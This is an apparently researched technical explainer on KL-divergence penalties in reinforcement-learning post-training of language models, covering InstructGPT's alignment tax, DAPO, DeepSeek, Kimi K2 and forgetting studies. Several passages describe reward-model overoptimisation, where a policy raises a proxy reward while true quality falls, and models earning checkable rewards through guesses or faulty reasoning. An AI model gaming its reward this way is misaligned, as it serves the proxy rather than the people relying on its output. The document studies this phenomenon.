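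But an estimate with the right average can still push the model in the wrong direction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, finds this problem with K3 when a token is much less probable under the current model than under the reference. If the token's probability is 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the current model, K3's gradient pushes it up with a weight of 999. The developers correct this by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. When that ratio is close to 1, the weight drops to 6.9. They report that the original estimate's noisy updates lowered the quality of later samples and made training unstable. Some of developers' trouble with KL penalties may therefore come from the estimate rather than the constraint.

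### InstructGPT's alignment tax

The best-known early measurements of the alignment tax come from on-policy training with a KL penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 using a reward model and PPO. They also tried adding a supervised loss on ordinary pretraining text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

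The version with $\gamma=0$ is called PPO, and the version with the extra loss is called PPO-ptx. The extra loss is a likelihood term computed on general text instead of chosen answers.

The table shows results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, DROP tests reading that involves counting and arithmetic, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

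| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Training with PPO lowered the model's score by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and by 13 on translation. Adding pretraining text during training recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Labellers liked the model's replies about as much as they did without it.

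The remedy was less effective without examples in the prompt. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. The model trained only with SFT scored 15.79, so most of the decline from GPT-3 may come from the supervised phase rather than from PPO.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses by raising the KL coefficient. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, left out the pretraining text, and measured the divergence from the original GPT model. Even at a coefficient of 2.0, 100 times the default, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell considerably. When they included pretraining text, they found a weight for it that reversed both losses and lowered the reward only slightly.

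This is probably because the KL penalty applies to every answer the model might give to a training prompt, but not to its answers to other prompts. The training prompts were requests from OpenAI's customers, more than half of them for writing or brainstorming. A model can stay close to its reference on such requests and still change how it answers questions about a passage. Pretraining text is much more varied than these requests.

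However, the test used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which makes the result less clear. At that size, GPT-3 scored 58.86 on SQuADv2 with examples in the prompt, SFT alone scored 46.62, and PPO scored 48.11. SFT alone lowered the score at least as much as the full PPO recipe did, so PPO may have caused little damage for a stronger penalty to prevent. The comparison between SFT and PPO is inexact because the PPO runs started from a separate supervised model that had also trained on some pretraining text. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped the 175-billion-parameter model, where PPO scored 14 points lower than SFT.

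The KL penalty was still useful alongside the pretraining text. Human ratings were poor with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining text also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, but doubled the training time.

Alibaba used both a KL penalty and a pretraining loss in training its first Qwen models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a KL coefficient of 0.04 and describes the penalty as strong enough to prevent losses in common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but does not claim this for code and mathematics. Too much weight on the pretraining loss weakened alignment, and too little barely reduced the alignment tax.

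### What the penalty does about a faulty reward

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. Measuring overoptimisation precisely requires knowing the true quality of every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model. They then trained GPT-3-type models to maximise a proxy's score and tracked the gold reward.

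The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given proxy. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20 nats and is down to 0.79 at 100 nats. Larger proxies and more training data improved the outcome, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the same formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

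Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

This result conflicts with InstructGPT less than it seems to. A KL penalty can stop the model near its peak quality even if it doesn't raise that peak. Without a penalty, a developer has to decide when to stop training, and human labels are too expensive to track true quality throughout. InstructGPT may have done badly with a KL coefficient of zero because those runs continued past the peak, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

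Gao and colleagues measured the quality of replies, not general ability, so their result doesn't show whether a KL penalty protects a model's skill at mathematics or programming.

### Checkable rewards and the case for removing the penalty

For many mathematics and programming tasks, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code. A higher reward then nearly always means a better result, so there is much less reason to constrain the model to outputs that the reward scores reliably. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from early 2025, still kept a KL penalty in its GRPO objective (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

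*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the constraint. Its developers argue that the constraint is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, because learned reward models can be exploited. Their starting point, Qwen2.5-32B, was a pretrained model that solved almost none of the AIME 2024 problems, so there was little reason to preserve its way of solving them.

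The trained model solved 50% of those problems, compared with 30% for the developers' first GRPO run, so training can succeed without a KL penalty. The result isn't evidence that removing the penalty helped, because the gain in the step-by-step comparison came from other changes, such as looser clipping and leaving out prompts that the model always or never solves. A mathematics evaluation also doesn't measure changes in the model's other abilities.

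Other developers have also dropped the penalty, for different reasons. *UloRL* (2025) adopts DAPO's choice for training on very long answers. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how long to reason, and sets the coefficient to zero because the starting model rarely answers quickly or stops early, and a penalty would make these behaviours harder to learn. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs alongside the model in training.

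The last example is not relevant to whether a penalty protects capability. The other two are about how well the model learns the new task, so a developer could accept their arguments and still worry that the model will lose older abilities.

### Who keeps a constraint

DeepSeek still includes a KL penalty in the objective for V3.2, but varies its strength by task. The developers found that a weak penalty, or none, could improve results in mathematics. They score reasoning and agent tasks with rules, and general tasks with a generative reward model that uses separate criteria for each prompt. The V3.2 report doesn't link the strength of the penalty to the type of reward, though a weaker penalty for mathematics fits the idea that the penalty is less necessary when rewards can be checked.

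DeepSeek's developers also added a constraint that applies only to bad answers. Their system generates a large batch of answers and then makes several updates, so by the later updates the model may have changed since it wrote them. If an answer has a negative advantage and the current model gives it a much lower probability per token than the earlier model did, the system leaves it out of the update. The developers report that this makes some unstable runs stable. This result fits Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing, in which lowering the probability of already improbable text does the most damage.

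*Euston* (2026) keeps a KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, while training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model not to go along with false mathematical claims. The reward depends on whether the model's final verdict, true or false, matches the label. The paper notes that such a weak penalty leaves the model free to move away from the reference model, which makes the separate test of general ability essential. A model can also earn the reward with faulty reasoning or a guess, which illustrates the limits of checkable rewards.

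A KL penalty can also stabilise training without protecting any earlier ability. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without the penalty got worse over time when the reward came only at the end of each task. The penalty measured the distance from the model that had generated the latest batch, so it worked more like clipping. The result supports limiting the size of each update, but it gives little evidence about whether to keep a model close to its starting point.

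### Protecting other abilities with data

If a model trains only on mathematics problems, its reward does not fall when it forgets how to translate. One remedy is to train on the other tasks too. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, because training on them one after another often makes a model forget what it learned earlier. Losing ability on one of these tasks then lowers the reward during training.

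Another remedy comes from InstructGPT. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used it for Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025. According to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, the developers selected high-quality examples by hand and added a supervised loss on them to the reinforcement learning objective to keep the model from forgetting them. They also call this loss PTX.

K2's training also mixed both types of reward. The Kimi website lists mathematics and competition programming as tasks with checkable results, and writing a research report as one without. For tasks without checkable results, the model acts as its own critic, and the developers keep updating the critic with results from checkable tasks. These updates reduce errors in the reward itself, while the supervised loss counters forgetting.

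*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to mix in old data. It treats a model as a mixture of an old and a new kind of output. SFT on new data alone drives the share of old outputs to zero, even if the model could represent both kinds perfectly. If 10% of the training data are old examples, the best solution keeps a 10% share for the old kind. With a reinforcement learning objective, old examples leave the average update unchanged but prevent batches that happen to contain no old outputs. Such batches would push the model towards the new kind alone. Real abilities overlap much more than these two kinds of output, so the percentages don't carry over directly.

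### Why on-policy learning may move the model less

On-policy training may also preserve abilities without a constraint term. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the methods' best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

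With GRPO, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, and on mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

Their explanation is that many different models can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio between the two correct ones, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. If the reference solution were the second answer, SFT on it would raise that answer's probability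 to 1, a divergence of 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution in this sense. The proof assumes that the set of models training can reach is convex, which is doubtful for a neural network.

One experiment compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which part of on-policy training matters. GRPO learns from the model's own correct and incorrect answers, while a simpler on-policy method learns only from the correct ones. SFT uses correct answers from an outside source, and a version of SimPO adds incorrect answers from another model. The two on-policy methods gave similar results, and both changed the model less and preserved more ability than SFT and SimPO did. Whether a method lowered the probability of bad answers therefore did not explain the difference.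 Lowering that probability did much damage on GSM8K-RANK, but it may be less dangerous when the model keeps sampling new answers, although this comparison used only one task and one small model.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and propose that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the training method. If so, a developer could estimate the damage without testing every older ability.

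The most detailed experiment used a small image classifier that was first trained to recognise items of clothing and to tell even from odd handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many correct solutions. The experiment compared how well different quantities predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing, using the $R^2$ of a quadratic curve, where 1 means perfect prediction.

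| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

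The usual KL penalty corresponds to the second row. The low values for weight changes agree with the results for NSPO, which moved the parameters further than other methods but preserved more ability.

A further test supports the view that the divergence contributes to forgetting. The researchers calculated which correct labels would change the classifier least, then ran SFT on them. The classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning preserved ability as well as reinforcement learning did. These results suggest that what a model learns to output matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

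The evidence is weaker for language models, where the $R^2$ was 0.71. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 0.96 for the relationship in general, but that figure comes from the image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the two figures to noise in their estimates. They acknowledge that they cannot explain in detail why a larger divergence on one task disrupts others, and that larger models may behave differently.

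*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found the same overall pattern. GRPO moved the model less than SFT and caused smaller losses on other tasks, and SFT on answers from the GRPO-trained model also reduced forgetting. But across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. The estimates used only 100 examples, which adds noise, but the paper concludes that the relationship isn't fully understood.

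Earlier work gives two more reasons for caution. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL to compare how far different methods have optimised a reward. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while the divergence stays low. In InstructGPT, a penalty 100 times stronger than usual should have kept the model much closer to GPT on the training prompts, yet reading comprehension did not fully recover.
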